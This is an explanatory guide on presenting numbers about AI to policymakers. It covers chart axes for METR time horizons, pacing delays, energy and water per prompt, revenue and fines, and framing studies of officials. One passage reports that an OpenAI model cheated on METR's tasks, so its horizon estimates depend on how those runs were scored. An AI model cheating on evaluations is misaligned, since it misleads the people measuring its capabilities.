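Equal distances stand for equal amounts on a linear axis and equal multiples on a logarithmic axis. Steady exponential growth is therefore a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The table gives the heights of four points on a linear chart and a logarithmic chart, each 100 millimetres tall with 12 hours at the top. The logarithmic chart starts at one minute.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Height on the linear chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
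|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 0.5 mm | 19 mm |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 8 mm | 62 mm |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 44 mm | 88 mm |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 100 mm | 100 mm |

A reader of the linear chart would conclude that there was almost no progress until 2025 and that nearly all of it came after that. On the logarithmic chart, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is one of the smaller ones. The logarithmic axis also makes uncertainty look smaller. The range for Opus 4.6 covers 38 millimetres on it, but would extend half a metre up the linear chart, far beyond the top of the page.

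In 2020, Romano and colleagues showed Americans a graph of COVID-19 deaths with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84 per cent of those who saw the linear graph answered correctly, compared with 41 per cent of those who saw the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions, and the two groups differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred. But in a Canadian experiment the same year, Sevi and colleagues found that the choice of axis did not affect support for confinement measures.

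There is better evidence that logarithmic charts confuse people than that they change people's politics. The question about deaths in a week concerned an amount, which readers can judge by eye on a linear axis. Someone asking whether AI progress has sped up needs to see a growth rate, which a logarithmic axis shows more clearly. People reading charts during the pandemic also had plenty of other information about the disease, while a legislator may see one chart about AI all year. A committee paper that uses a logarithmic axis could label the gridlines "1 minute, 10 minutes, 100 minutes" and state in the caption that each is ten times the one below.

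A logarithmic axis can also mislead about capability, because equal multiples may not be equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. If so, exponential growth in the time horizon does not by itself show that AI is improving exponentially.

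### How far to trust the latest horizons

METR has repeatedly warned against reading its recent figures too literally. Its January set had 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

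Cheating adds to the problem. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from June 2026, which depend on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated:

- About 11 hours if cheating counts as failure.
- About 71 hours if those runs are left out.
- More than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

In working time, the three estimates are about a day and a half, nine days and nearly seven weeks. METR considers none of them a robust measurement, and a briefing that picks one is giving a figure that depends as much on how cheating was scored as on what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure seems the natural choice for someone who wants to know whether the model will do honest work, but it may understate what the model can do, since a run that ended in cheating might otherwise have succeeded.

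*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements and found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where success required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, METR staff found none of the results useful. A time horizon measured on tasks that a computer can mark is therefore weak evidence about jobs that consist mostly of deciding what to do.

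The same article states that the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, but that plot, from March 2025, showed them doubling every seven months. The four-month figure matches the later trend that starts in 2023, so a writer who quotes a doubling time should also give the trend's start date.

### Years of progress in one year

Some company safety frameworks define a danger threshold as a rate of progress, since a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set one at two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, within a single year. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, and estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35) in a year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework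 of April 2025 set its highest threshold for self-improvement at producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

"Twice as fast" means squaring the yearly multiple, not doubling it. A reader who took Anthropic's threshold to be 70 times a year would put it far too low. "Two years in one" avoids that mistake, and readers can understand it without knowing about compute, but its meaning depends entirely on which past years serve as the baseline.

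METR applied this kind of measure in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmark tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, one year brings about two years of progress at the earlier pace. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

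METR's speed-up of 1.9 is not the same as crossing Anthropic's 2024 threshold, although both can be described as "two years in one". Anthropic's baseline was 2018 to 2024 and METR's began in 2024. If progress was already faster by then, 1.9 of METR's years contain more than 1.9 of Anthropic's. The quantities also differ, since one is effective compute and the other is benchmark scores. With baseline growth of 35 times a year, speed-ups of 1.1, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.9 would give yearly multiples of about 50, 145, 860 and 30,000, so an uncertainty that looks modest in years is enormous in compute.

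A framework may also require an estimate of how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR guesses about 80 per cent. AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.7 times the old one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

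### Six weeks or three days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

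The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The six-week figure measures how much later one activity starts at one company. Dangerous capabilities are postponed by about 6 per cent of that time, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

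The same model gives a much larger effect for a shorter, repeated pause. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures model, with superintelligence as the end point.

| Pause | Outcome postponed | Modelled delay |
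|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, once, before pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14 days for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14 days for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14 days for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
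| 60 to 90 days for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60 days for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The rows for 14 days assume that the company keeps the rule throughout the period of fastest progress. Lifland's estimate for 60 to 90 days generously applies the rule to every small improvement from January 2027. The delays only partly add up over successive models, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock's "only 126 days" is more than twice as long as the wait, but they wrote "only" because they were comparing it with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

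Critics have also restated the pause as a speed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the 14-day wait to slowing a car near a cliff from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The AI Futures Project's own numbers give a slightly larger slowdown. Its median date for automating nearly all white-collar work is July 2027, about seven and a half months after the announcement, and adding four weeks to a journey of that length is equivalent to slowing from 90 to about 80 kilometres an hour.

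All these results depend on how the model represents research. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI gets better more slowly at judging what is really valuable, a skill that is hard to train. That one change moves the automation of most white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. A model whose dates can move by 20 months cannot predict any date to within three days. It can still estimate the difference between two runs better than it estimates either date, because the runs share most of their errors. But if progress depended more on new pretraining runs than the model assumes, the six-week delay would set the outcome back by more.

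The case for reporting six weeks is that outsiders can, in principle, check it, and that it measures what the company gave up. If rivals are three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. It is also the extra time the security staff get before the new model exists, even if the outcome barely changes. But the company may have given up nothing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway.

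Two or three days is the more relevant figure for a legislator who wants time to prepare for dangerous AI, because delaying training runs doesn't help them unless it also delays the danger. But that figure comes from a contested simulation, while the six weeks is a fact about a company's schedule. If AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, doubles every 131 days, stopping all progress for six weeks would forgo a 25 per cent increase in that length, and stopping for two and a half days would forgo an increase of about 1 per cent.

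OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, instead of time. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better, so the pause would last as long as that work took. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls the idea good but less good than other pacing proposals, partly because a company could game the measure. Few legislators could say whether a given perplexity is high or low, so a bill that set such a limit would need examples of existing models above and below it.

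A briefing on Anthropic's delay can give both durations and make clear what each one measures: "Anthropic will start training its next model at least six weeks late, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters who expect very fast progress estimate that this postpones dangerous AI by two or three days, because the company's other research continues."

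## Putting electricity, water and money into familiar terms

Few people have a feel for a terawatt-hour or a billion dollars, so writers on AI convert such amounts into seconds of television, numbers of homes or minutes of a company's revenue. Researchers have tested conversions like these mainly on government budgets, cars and groceries. They usually help a little, but a wrong one can spread widely before anyone checks it.

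### Millions, billions and trillions

In March 2021 President Biden put the cost of a programme for Central America at "almost $800 billion". The real figure was $750 million. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) uses the slip to illustrate that people often react in much the same way to two public sums even when one is many times larger than the other.

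In the first of four experiments, each with about 400 online participants, people rated from 0 to 100 how well a COVID-19 relief measure would deal with the economic damage. Some read national totals ($100 billion or $2 trillion) and others read payments to individuals ($1,200 or $24,000). In both cases the larger sum was 20 times the smaller. People rated the larger national total about 10 points higher than the smaller one, and the larger individual payment 36 points higher. The comparison isn't exact, because a national package pays for much more than cheques.

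In the next two experiments, participants briefly saw the prices of eight government programmes, then ranked them from memory and were paid for accuracy. Someone guessing at random would, on average, put 14 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order. In the last experiment, people chose which of two programmes to fund.

| Test | Prices as national totals | Prices in a smaller unit |
|---|---|---|
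| Pairs ranked correctly, out of 28 | 17.9 | 19.2 (dollars per person) |
| Pairs ranked correctly, out of 28 | 18.3 | 19.9 ("capitol domes") |
| Chose the cheaper programme | 63% | 69% (dollars per person) |

The team invented a unit called the capitol dome, equal to $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. No participant had used it before, yet it helped about as much as dollars per person, so the gain seems to come from smaller numbers being easier to remember. Even with the smaller numbers, people still got about 30 per cent of the pairs wrong.

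Saiewitz and Piercey (2019), in *Too Big to Comprehend?*, found that support for a spending proposal was about the same whether it cost $718 billion or $718 million. Support did differ when people read the same costs as $5,744 or $5.74 per U.S. household. Readers may overlook the word after "718", much as people overlooked the unit in the unit-effect experiments.

Dividing the cost of an AI bill by the number of households puts it in familiar terms. The United States has about 130 million households, so a testing office that costs $30 million a year comes to 23 cents per household, and a $3 billion subsidy for chip factories comes to $23. Readers can then see that one costs a hundred times as much as the other. But almost any sum looks trivial in this form, even one that is badly wasted. Per-household costs are therefore better for comparing programmes than for deciding whether one of them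 is worth the money.

### Comparison sentences

*Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) uses the word "perspective" for a sentence that puts a number in familiar terms. The researchers had online workers write perspectives for figures from news articles, then tested some of them in three randomised experiments with over 3,200 people. Readers who saw the perspectives were better at recalling figures they had read, estimating figures they had not read, and spotting figures that the researchers had altered.

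A typical example comes from Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*: "695,000 square kilometers is about the size of Texas". Perspectives of this kind still helped readers up to six weeks later, according to Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, who then compared three ways of producing them for sums of money. For $100 million, the three methods gave:

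- "about $0.30 per person in the United States", from a fixed rule;
- about the cost of a high-end private jet, from suggestions by online workers;
- a share of something related to the article, such as 0.01 per cent of the US military budget in a story about defence, or 4 per cent of all baseball salaries in a story about the Cincinnati Reds.

People acting as news editors liked the fixed rule about as much as the tailored comparisons, and liked both more than the workers' suggestions. No method suited every sentence or every editor. The study recorded the editors' preferences, though, and the sentence an editor prefers may not be the one readers understand best.

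The tailored comparisons also show how much the baseline matters, since $100 million can be a hundredth of a per cent of one total and 4 per cent of another. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, chose a baseline for its own audience when it described spending on data centres. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise a further 75 per cent in 2026, to at least $700 billion (*Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, Kauf (2026) finds that the five companies' spending is larger than worldwide investment in oil and gas production. Energy officials know roughly how big that industry is. A general reader may get more from "about $85 for every person on Earth", although most people will pay none of it directly.

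### Units that people can count

Some units are easier to grasp because they stand for separate things. *Making Each Unit Count* (Lembregts and van den Bergh, 2018) reports seven studies and finds that the gap between 25 and 50 chocolates looks larger than the gap between 500 and 1,000 grams of chocolate. Rotterdam School of Management (2019) describes two more of the researchers' results. People saw a bigger difference between 2 and 13 one-minute tasks than between 2 and 13 minutes of tasks, and they were more likely to choose the less sugary soft drink when they read the sugar content in cubes instead of grams.

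The effect fades as the counts grow. It is clear for 2 against 13 but much weaker for 113 against 125. Countable units therefore work better for small counts, such as a few drops of water, than for hundreds of thousands of homes. They are also less helpful to people who are good with numbers or know the subject well.

The familiarity of a unit also affects how people read a figure. In *Kilo what?*, Herberz, Brosch and Hahnel (2020) asked 497 German drivers and Swiss students to judge cars by their energy use. People's ratings responded about 25 per cent more strongly to differences between cars when the figures were in litres per 100 kilometres, the usual unit there, than when they were in kilowatt-hours. Ratings also responded more strongly to litres than to gallons, which give smaller numbers, so the size of the numbers does not explain the result. The students did worse with the unfamiliar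 units even with the conversion rates in front of them.

In a third experiment, some people saw an efficient car rated in kilowatt-hours beside a less efficient one rated in litres. They judged the efficient car less favourably, and were willing to pay less for its efficiency, than people who saw both cars rated in litres. A table of AI's energy use that mixes units may skew readers' comparisons in the same way.

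The most familiar unit of electricity is probably the kilowatt-hour, which appears on household bills. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is 485 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 59 per person worldwide, which is roughly what an American household uses in two days.

### Five drops per prompt

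In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Google each published figures for a single chatbot request. *The Gentle Singularity*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, covered ChatGPT in June, and *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) covered Gemini in August.

| | Google, median text prompt | OpenAI, average query |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.34 watt-hours |
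| The company's comparison | Less than nine seconds of television | An oven for a little over a second, or an efficient bulb for a couple of minutes |
| Water | 0.26 millilitres | 0.32 millilitres |
| The company's comparison | About five drops | One fifteenth of a teaspoon |
| Water in teaspoons | One nineteenth | One fifteenth |

Altman's two comparisons describe the same energy, but the oven runs for one second and the other example lasts two minutes. Someone who wanted the figure to sound tiny would pick the oven. Google's nine seconds of television implies a set that draws about 100 watts, and the same prompt would run a 50-watt set for 17 seconds.

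The two companies' figures can't be used to tell which chatbot uses less electricity, because they may count different things. Google's 0.24 watt-hours includes the electricity used by idle machines, supporting hardware and cooling. When Google counted only the AI chips at work, the figure fell to 0.10 watt-hours, which Vahdat and Dean consider a substantial underestimate. Altman did not explain what his figure of 0.34 covers. Mytton's *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* lists the details a reader would need, including which model the figure refers to, whether it includes cooling, and what happens to it when someone uploads a document or asks for an image.

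A median can also be far below the average. If 90 prompts in 100 use 0.24 watt-hours and the other 10 use 10 watt-hours each, the median is 0.24 and the average is about 1.2. The median fairly describes a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate the company's electricity use by a factor of about five.

Google's water figure covers the water its data centres use, but not the water power stations use to generate their electricity. By one academic estimate for the United States, data centres account for only about 15 per cent of AI's water consumption. If that share applied to Google, and it may not, a prompt would consume about 1.7 millilitres, a third of a teaspoon, which is still very little for one person.

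### 485 terawatt-hours in total

The IEA projected in its first report of 2026 that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, almost double the 2025 figure. In November it projected about 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) described the projection as a doubling. Either estimate could be called a doubling, but the 50-terawatt-hour difference would supply nearly 5 million American homes for a year.

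The tiny figure and the huge one can both be right. Suppose each of the 8.2 billion people on Earth sent ten median Gemini prompts a day:

- 8.2 billion × 10 × 0.24 watt-hours = about 20 gigawatt-hours a day.
- 20 gigawatt-hours × 365 = about 7 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.5 per cent of 485.

Data centres use electricity for much more than chatbots. They store files, stream video and run companies' software, and much of their AI work is training models, making images and video, or running agents that call a model many times for a single request. Quoting 485 terawatt-hours as the energy use of chatbots therefore greatly overstates it. It is equally wrong to cite nine seconds of television as proof that AI has little effect on the grid.

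Total energy use can rise even when energy per prompt falls. Google reported that its median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, but the saving disappears if people send 33 times as many prompts. Mytton expects AI to become more efficient and its total consumption to rise anyway.

Data centres' electricity use grew almost six times as fast as the world's in 2025, but accounted for only about a twelfth of the increase in world demand. According to the IEA, data centres' use rose by 17 per cent and the world's by 3 per cent. (Kauf's slides round the 17 up to "almost 20%" beside a chart that gives 17.) A rise of 17 per cent to 485 terawatt-hours adds about 70. World demand is about 28,000 terawatt-hours, so a 3 per cent rise adds roughly 800.

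### Homes, megawatts and national supply

Whether a figure is useful depends on who is asking.

| Question | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Should I use a chatbot less to save energy? | Energy per prompt, times one person's prompts | 50 prompts a day use about 4 kilowatt-hours a year |
| Can the local grid supply this site? | The site's highest power draw, in megawatts | 120 megawatts, day and night |
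| Does the country need more power stations? | Terawatt-hours a year, and the share of national demand | 6.7 to 12 per cent of US electricity by 2028 |

The last example comes from a 2024 US government-funded report that Mytton quotes. The IEA puts data centres at around 3 per cent of world electricity demand in 2030. Both estimates can be right, because data centres are concentrated in a few large economies. The world figure would lead an American official to plan for too little demand, and an official in a country with hardly any data centres to plan for too much.

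IEA (2025) slides express the electricity use of single data centres in household equivalents. A large data centre today uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. The largest one under construction would use as much as 2 million households, and the largest one announced as much as 5 million. The ratios between these figures are easy to see, and a town council can compare the first figure with its own population.

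The number of homes that use as much electricity as a given site depends on where the homes are. An American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, and a typical European one uses about a third of that. A site that draws 120 megawatts all year uses about 1,050 gigawatt-hours, as much as 100,000 American households or 300,000 European ones. A campaigner in France and a developer in Texas could therefore accurately describe the same site with figures that differ by a factor of three.

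Household equivalents also don't show when the electricity is needed. Homes use most in the evening, while a data centre draws power around the clock. A grid operator has to cover the highest combined demand, so it needs a figure like "120 megawatts", even though that means less to most other people. Megawatts and gigawatts measure power, while terawatt-hours measure energy used over a period, which is the same difference as between FLOP/s and FLOP. Drawing one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours.

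### The data centre in Cerrillos

*Empire of AI* (2025), a book by the journalist Karen Hao, describes a campaign against a data centre that Google proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile. It originally stated that the data centre could use over a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. That figure was too high by a factor of 1,000, although the comparison was good in form, with a concrete reference and a simple ratio.

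Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, found the error with two divisions. Hao's notes gave the town's water use in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres:

- 5,097,946 litres ÷ 365 days = about 14,000 litres a day.
- 14,000 litres ÷ 88,000 people = 0.16 litres per person per day.

The reported water figure is too low for anyone to live on. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, points out that an adult needs to drink two to four litres a day and that the average Chilean buys 180 litres a day from the public supply. Masley guessed that someone had recorded cubic metres as litres, which would make the figure 1,000 times too low.

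Hao and a Chilean collaborator then investigated. Hao (2025) reports that the mistake came from a Chilean government document, which labelled its figures as "litros de agua" when they were in cubic metres. Hao took responsibility for not having tested the number against common sense, and published the corrected sum:

- 169 litres a second × 31,536,000 seconds = 5.33 billion litres a year for the data centre.
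- 5.33 billion ÷ 5.10 billion for the residents = 1.045.

The revised sentence says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". With the right unit, each resident uses about 159 litres a day, close to the national average. Undark (2025), republishing a WIRED article, incorrectly described the figure as "off by a magnitude of 1,000". The correct phrase is a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude.

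The argument continued after the correction because 169 litres a second is the most Google could have drawn. Masley compared the site with a Google data centre in Oregon that used a fifth of a similar-sized permit, and guessed that the Chilean one would normally use around 3.8 million litres a day. Masley also preferred to compare the Chilean site with the whole water system, which serves about 650,000 people.

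| Data centre's yearly use | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5.33 billion litres (maximum) | Residents of Cerrillos, wrong unit | 1,045 times as much |
| 5.33 billion litres (maximum) | Residents of Cerrillos, right unit | 1.045 times as much |
| 5.33 billion litres (maximum) | The whole water system | 10% |
| 1.39 billion litres (Masley's guess) | Residents of Cerrillos | 27% |
| 1.39 billion litres (Masley's guess) | The whole water system | 2.6% |

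Masley's post gives the yearly total as 1.77 billion litres, but 3.8 million litres a day comes to 1.39 billion a year. The error hardly matters here, because either total is about 3 per cent of the system.

Hao's reasons for keeping the maximum were that researchers disagree on how far to discount it and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought a 48 per cent increase in the Spanish region of Aragon. The maximum is the right figure for an official deciding on a permit, because the permit would allow that much, and "could use" describes it accurately. A resident wondering what will happen to the water supply could easily misread that phrase, and would be better served by an estimate of expected use, if anyone can make one.

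Hao also corrected the book's claim that AI might "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The underlying study estimated withdrawal, which is all the water that data centres and power stations take from a source, including what they return. Its estimate for consumption, the water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large. The difference is important in a dry region because other people can use the returned water.

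A writer can catch most errors of this size by converting the figure to an amount per person per day. This check would not have caught the wrong verb, because both numbers are plausible.

### A fine in minutes of revenue

New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like the cost of a public programme, that sum is hard to judge without a comparison. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported:

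- $17 billion ÷ 92 days = about $185 million a day.
- $185 million ÷ 1,440 minutes = about $128,000 a minute.
- $1 million ÷ $128,000 = about 8 minutes.

"Eight minutes of revenue" is a vivid comparison, but it goes out of date quickly. A year earlier, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, the same fine would have equaled an hour and a half of revenue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the law's heavier duties begin, it would equal about 17 hours.

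The EU's AI Act avoids this drift by setting the maximum fine as a share of turnover. For developers of general-purpose models, the limit is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' turnover, whatever the company's size.

Revenue is only one possible denominator, and it doesn't show what a company has left after expenses. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so the fine can't be expressed as minutes of profit. Whether the fine deters a company depends on how it compares with what the company would gain by breaking the rule. Reporting an incident on time takes a few days of staff work, which costs far less than the $1 million fine. But if the report would drive customers away, losing just 0.1% of a week's revenue, which is about $1.3 billion for Anthropic, would cost more than the maximum fine.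 Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught, which the "eight minutes" comparison leaves out.

### Annualised and quarterly, gross and net

Reports on AI companies give revenue in several forms that look alike. Quarterly revenue is what a company took in over three months. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually the latest month multiplied by 12, so for a growing company it is higher than the past year's sales.

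In September 2026 many outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, a gross figure that counted sales through partners in full. In October Axios reported that revenue was $20 billion lower, and at the end of November The Wall Street Journal put it at about $50 billion, which was not a gross figure. Revenue was roughly unchanged from two months before, but a reader who saw only the first and last figures would think that sales had collapsed.

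Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $30. On a gross basis the developer reports $100 of revenue and $30 of costs, and on a net basis it reports $70 of revenue. It keeps $70 either way, but its reported revenue is 43 per cent higher on a gross basis.

Anthropic counts partner sales in full, so comparing the two companies takes several steps:

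1. OpenAI's $50 billion beside Anthropic's $17 billion makes OpenAI look three times as large, but the first figure is for a year and the second for a quarter.
2. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, so quarter against quarter Anthropic was 70 per cent larger.
3. OpenAI's annualised figure is 1.4 times as high when it counts partner sales in full. If the same ratio held for the quarter, its revenue on Anthropic's basis was about $14 billion, and Anthropic was about 20 per cent larger.

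Comparisons of losses also depend on the measure used. The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion at OpenAI for the quarter. Anthropic's net loss was more than twice as large, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Its operating loss was $567 million, about a twentieth of OpenAI's, although OpenAI's adjusted figure excludes some costs. A legislator who asks which company is losing more money could therefore get opposite answers from two accurate briefings. None of these figures determines which companies the state laws cover, because the laws' $500 million threshold is based on revenue from the previous calendar year.

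### What compliance costs

Companies usually give the cost of a rule as a sum of money, while supporters of the rule tend to prefer a percentage. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave the figures needed for both. It estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. Checks to verify compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, and the organisation using the system might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

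| Cost | Sum | Share of the system's €170,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | About 4% |
| With verification | €9,000–14,500 | 5–9% |
| User's oversight, each year | €5,000–8,000 | 3–5% |
| User's oversight over five years | €25,000–40,000 | 15–24% |

The first row would make the best headline for the Commission, and the last row would make the best one for an opponent. The figure in the last row is larger mainly because it covers five years and a different payer. A fair summary would separate the supplier's one-time cost from the user's annual cost.

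The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated in the same year that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study disputed the total, partly because they expected only a small share of AI systems to count as high-risk. Spread over five years and about 450 million people, the estimate comes to roughly €14 per person per year. That figure is easier to judge than a total in billions, so readers who disagree about it will be disagreeing about whether the law is worth the money.

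None of these estimates applies to frontier developers, whose costs have a very different denominator. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on the staff, audits and reports that New York and California require. This is an invented figure, and the share it represents depends on what it is divided by:

- 4.5 per cent of the $111 million in chip rental for a training run at the 10^26 threshold;
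- 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year;
- 0.007 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $17 billion a quarter.

Chip rental is the smallest of the three denominators and covers only part of the cost of developing a model, so 4.5 per cent overstates compliance's share of that cost. The hypothetical $5 million compliance cost is five times New York's maximum fine for a first violation, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine. An analysis of such a bill could state the cost in one sentence: "Compliance would cost each large developer about $5 million a year, which is at most 1 per cent of its revenue."

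## Testing how officials and the public read a figure

Most of the experiments described so far tested students, shoppers or online volunteers. Legislators and their staff, who read policy analysis as part of their job, might be harder to sway. Researchers have tested this with elected politicians, civil servants and development staff, mostly by adapting the disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman gave to students in 1981.

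### The disease problem with people in office

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the problem to members of parliament (MPs) in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli (2018) gave it to Italian public employees and managers. They also tested one version that replaced the disease with floods and another that raised the number at risk from 600 to 30,000. Belardinelli (2020) reprints the study in the thesis *Systematic deviations from rational decision-making in public administration*. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, gave a version with 12,000 patients to staff of the World Bank and of the Department for International Development (DfID), which then ran Britain's foreign aid. The figures for MPs and citizens come from the online supplement *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

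| Readers | People | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 307 | 28% | 78% | 50 points |
| Italian public workers, disease | 102 | 18% | 67% | 49 points |
| Italian public workers, floods | 246 | 17% | 79% | 62 points |
| Italian public workers, 30,000 at risk | 250 | 16% | 79% | 63 points |
| World Bank and DfID staff | 2,591 | 22% | 65% | 43 points |
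| MPs in three countries | 154 | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| Citizens of those countries | 1,557 | 36% | 71% | 35 points |

Politicians were about as easily swayed as everyone else. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are "as or more subject" to common errors of choice as other people, but their data on this problem do not show that politicians are more subject to them. If half the MPs read each wording, the margin of error on their 39-point gap is about 14 points, so the true gap could easily be smaller than the citizens' 35. Sheffer and Loewen also found a framing effect among 440 local politicians in the United States in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*.

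Missing information may explain part of these gaps. Banuri and colleagues note that their "saved" wording never says the other patients will die, so some staff may have assumed that those patients would recover. In *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins* (2016), a set of slides on the study, Dercon writes that the results "don't mean that organizations are biased". A ministry has reviewers, lawyers and a finance department, while the staff in the experiment answered alone.

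None of these experiments used an AI figure. The officials judged diseases, floods, school software and sports halls, so the results support only an educated guess about how a committee would react to figures such as 10^26 operations or a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

### Ratings, budgets and deadlines

Framing that affects what officials think of a service may not change what they do about it. In the second study in Belardinelli's thesis, 1,207 managers from Italian town halls imagined running a sports and culture department. They read either the share of customers satisfied with its sports facilities, between 75 and 95 per cent, or the matching share who were dissatisfied.

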